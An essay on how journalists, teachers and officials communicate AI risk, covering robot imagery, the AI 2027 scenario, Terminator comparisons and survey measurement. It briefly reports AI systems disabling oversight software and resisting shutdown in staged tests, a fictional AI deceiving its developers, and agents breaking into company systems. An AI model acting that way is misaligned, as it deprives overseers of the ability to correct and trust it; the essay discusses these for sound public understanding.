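Most AI has no body, so a picture of a humanoid robot above an article about chatbots shows something that isn't in the story. Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the usual style "a one-size-fits-all sci-fi fantasy" in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* The journalist interviewing her admits using such pictures because the alternatives tend to be company logos and photographs of screens.

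Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers free pictures of things such as the people, data and machinery behind AI. The project objects that sentient-looking robots hide the responsibility of the humans who build the technology. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* distinguishes pictures that are merely ugly from those that are inappropriate, and gives the example of an article about AI for small businesses illustrated with R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

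These are sound complaints about accuracy, but no good experiment has yet shown whether a better picture changes what readers believe. The experiment on words is a reason for caution, since the harm there had seemed just as obvious. Still, an editor can replace a picture with little effort, and a picture of something that isn't in the article is worth replacing even without proof that it does psychological damage.

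### Realistic scenarios

Someone who finds lists of risks too abstract might do better with a story without robot soldiers. The best-known attempt is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. The AI becomes harder to check, staff find signs that it has been deceiving them, and the story has two endings, depending on whether the company slows down. Robots appear mainly as workers, and in the worse ending the AI kills people with biological weapons.

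A scenario like this shows readers who gives the AI its powers and why nobody takes them away. They can then object to a particular step, which is far more useful than arguing about whether AI is "like *The Terminator*".

The dates and details in a realistic scenario like AI 2027 make it feel more likely, though by the conjunction rule each one makes the full story less likely. Such a scenario may mislead people more than a film does, because they know that Skynet is fiction. The belief it creates may also be hard to correct. Lee and Albarracín describe an experiment in which people read invented case studies suggesting that a taste for risk made someone a better or worse firefighter. Many kept believing this after learning that the cases were made up, especially if they had come up with their own explanation for it. Someone who has understood why OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027,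 loses control of its AI may likewise keep expecting that outcome after the evidence changes.

There is little evidence on how well such scenarios persuade the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that AI 2027 won attention but felt unrealistic because people underestimate how fast exponential growth builds up, though it acknowledges having no direct test of this for AI. Research on corrections provides only mixed support for using stories. In *You don't have to tell a story!*, Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020) compared corrections with and without a narrative and found that the narrative was not needed.

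A writer can reduce the confusion by giving two probabilities, one for the mechanism and one for the whole plot. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that a company loses control of an important AI system at 10%, and the chance that it happens in the way described at well under 1%. Presenting several scenarios with different endings would also help, provided the events leading to those endings differ too.

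### "Is this like *The Terminator*?"

Suppose a journalist puts this question to a researcher who has just described AI agents that ignore their instructions. The simplest reply is a denial:

"No. That's science fiction. Nobody serious is worried about killer robots."

This gives the journalist a clear quotation, and the part about robots is roughly right. But it offers no other account of the danger, which a correction needs in order to work. It also dismisses the true part of the comparison, Skynet's resistance to being switched off, so a journalist who later reads about similar behaviour in tests may feel misled.

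The researcher could instead agree:

"Yes, that's basically what we're afraid of."

The comparison is easy to remember, and the focus groups suggest that it need not make people laugh. But the listener must guess which part of the film the researcher means, and most people remember the robots. The comparison also leaves out how likely the danger is.

A better answer takes longer:

"The film is partly right. Its computer fights back when people try to switch it off, and in staged tests some AI systems have disabled the software meant to oversee them. A system that's switched off can't finish its task. The danger would come through computers, not robots, and this year AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Nobody has seen one escape human control for good. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of AI wiping us out, or leaving us permanently powerless, at about 5%,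 but researchers disagreed a lot."

This keeps the true part, mentions the robots once and then describes a mechanism instead. It also separates what has happened from what people fear. Kestin and Soares report that the 5% is the median of 1,321 answers. The average was 16.2%, because some researchers gave much higher figures. The question set no deadline. The survey came before the incidents of 2026, so a careful speaker would give its date and use a newer survey when one exists.

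Nobody has tested these three replies against one another, but the long one follows the research most closely. It takes about 40 seconds to say, and a journalist may print only one sentence of it. A researcher who expects this could instead say something short enough to print in full, such as, "The computer in that film is closer to the real worry than the robots are, and most researchers think the worst outcome is unlikely."

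### The charge of manipulation

Someone might object that all this is manipulation, because experts decide what the public ought to worry about and then choose words and stories to produce that worry. The objection has some force. Lee and Albarracín point out that changing the subject can alter people's opinion of a policy without correcting their false belief. Engagious planned to start with people's existing concerns and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks.

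A similar difficulty arises with the approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which proposes to mobilise people over jobs and children, partly to win rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that would also guard against catastrophe. Parents can decide whether they want both only if the campaign tells them about the second aim. Otherwise, some will be supporting a cause they have never heard of. The paper itself says campaigners should link the two causes deliberately.

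Editors and teachers direct attention whenever they choose a subject, so doing so can't be wrong in itself, but the audience should get reasons it can check. A reporter who describes a real hacking case, says how rare such cases are and gives the sceptics' best reply leaves readers free to disagree. Readers don't have that freedom if someone tells the same story because it is frightening and leaves out how rare such cases are.

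It also helps to ask whether the method would still work if the audience knew about it. The researcher could explain why each sentence of the long answer to the journalist was there without making the answer less effective. A campaign that depends on people overestimating a rare harm would be much less effective if they knew that. Anyone who raises the alarm when the evidence gets worse should be equally willing to say when a danger turns out to be smaller than expected.

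### Checks for editors, teachers and officials

An editor can start by choosing a picture that shows the robot in the story, or no robot if the story doesn't have one. The text should say what the AI did, who gave it access and whether the harm happened in a test or in ordinary use. If the headline mentions extinction, the article should give someone's estimate of the chance, with its date, and say how much others disagree. Lewandowsky and colleagues say a correction should be as prominent as the mistake, so a note at the bottom of the article isn't enough to correct a misleading headline.

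Teachers could have a class divide the plot of *The Terminator* into steps and ask the five questions for a grounded risk about each one. A week or two later, the teacher should ask the class to recall its answers, because Fazio and colleagues found that practice at recalling a fact-check reduced forgetting.

An official who hears a warning about AI should ask which steps have already happened and which existing safeguard would stop the next one. Someone with access to the real systems should then check the answers, as President Reagan's staff did after he saw *WarGames*. The official should also ask whether the proposed policy would make sense to someone who had never seen the film. A rule that lets staff quickly disconnect an AI system easily passes this test, but a ban on human-shaped robots does not, because most of the danger would remain.

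### Whether attention has moved

To measure whether any of this had worked, researchers could ask people what could go wrong with AI before showing them a list, so that the list doesn't influence their answers. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* uses long answers in people's own words for the same reason. Researchers would have to ask similar samples the same question every year and sort the answers by the same rules. Counting clicks or mentions of AI would not show this, because a popular robot film would raise both.

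Small changes would be hard to detect. If a quarter of people mention robots and each survey has 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four percentage points between two years. A fall from 25% to 23% could therefore be due to chance, though a fall to 20% would probably be real.

Surveys should also include true statements as well as false ones, because of the general scepticism that Hoes and colleagues found. Suppose people rate two claims from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true), with these invented results:

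| Claim | Before a campaign | After campaign A | After campaign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous AI would need a robot body | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criminals use AI to break into computer systems | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Both campaigns reduced the false belief by the same amount, but campaign A only made people doubt everything a little more, while campaign B helped them tell the two claims apart. A second survey some weeks later would show whether this difference lasted.

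The attention of people in power needs its own measure, since a minister can worry about fraud without spending anything on it. Researchers could compare the committee hours and money each danger receives with the strength of the evidence for it. More hearings on hacking and biological misuse would show that the attention that matters had moved, even if the public still enjoyed *Terminator* films.
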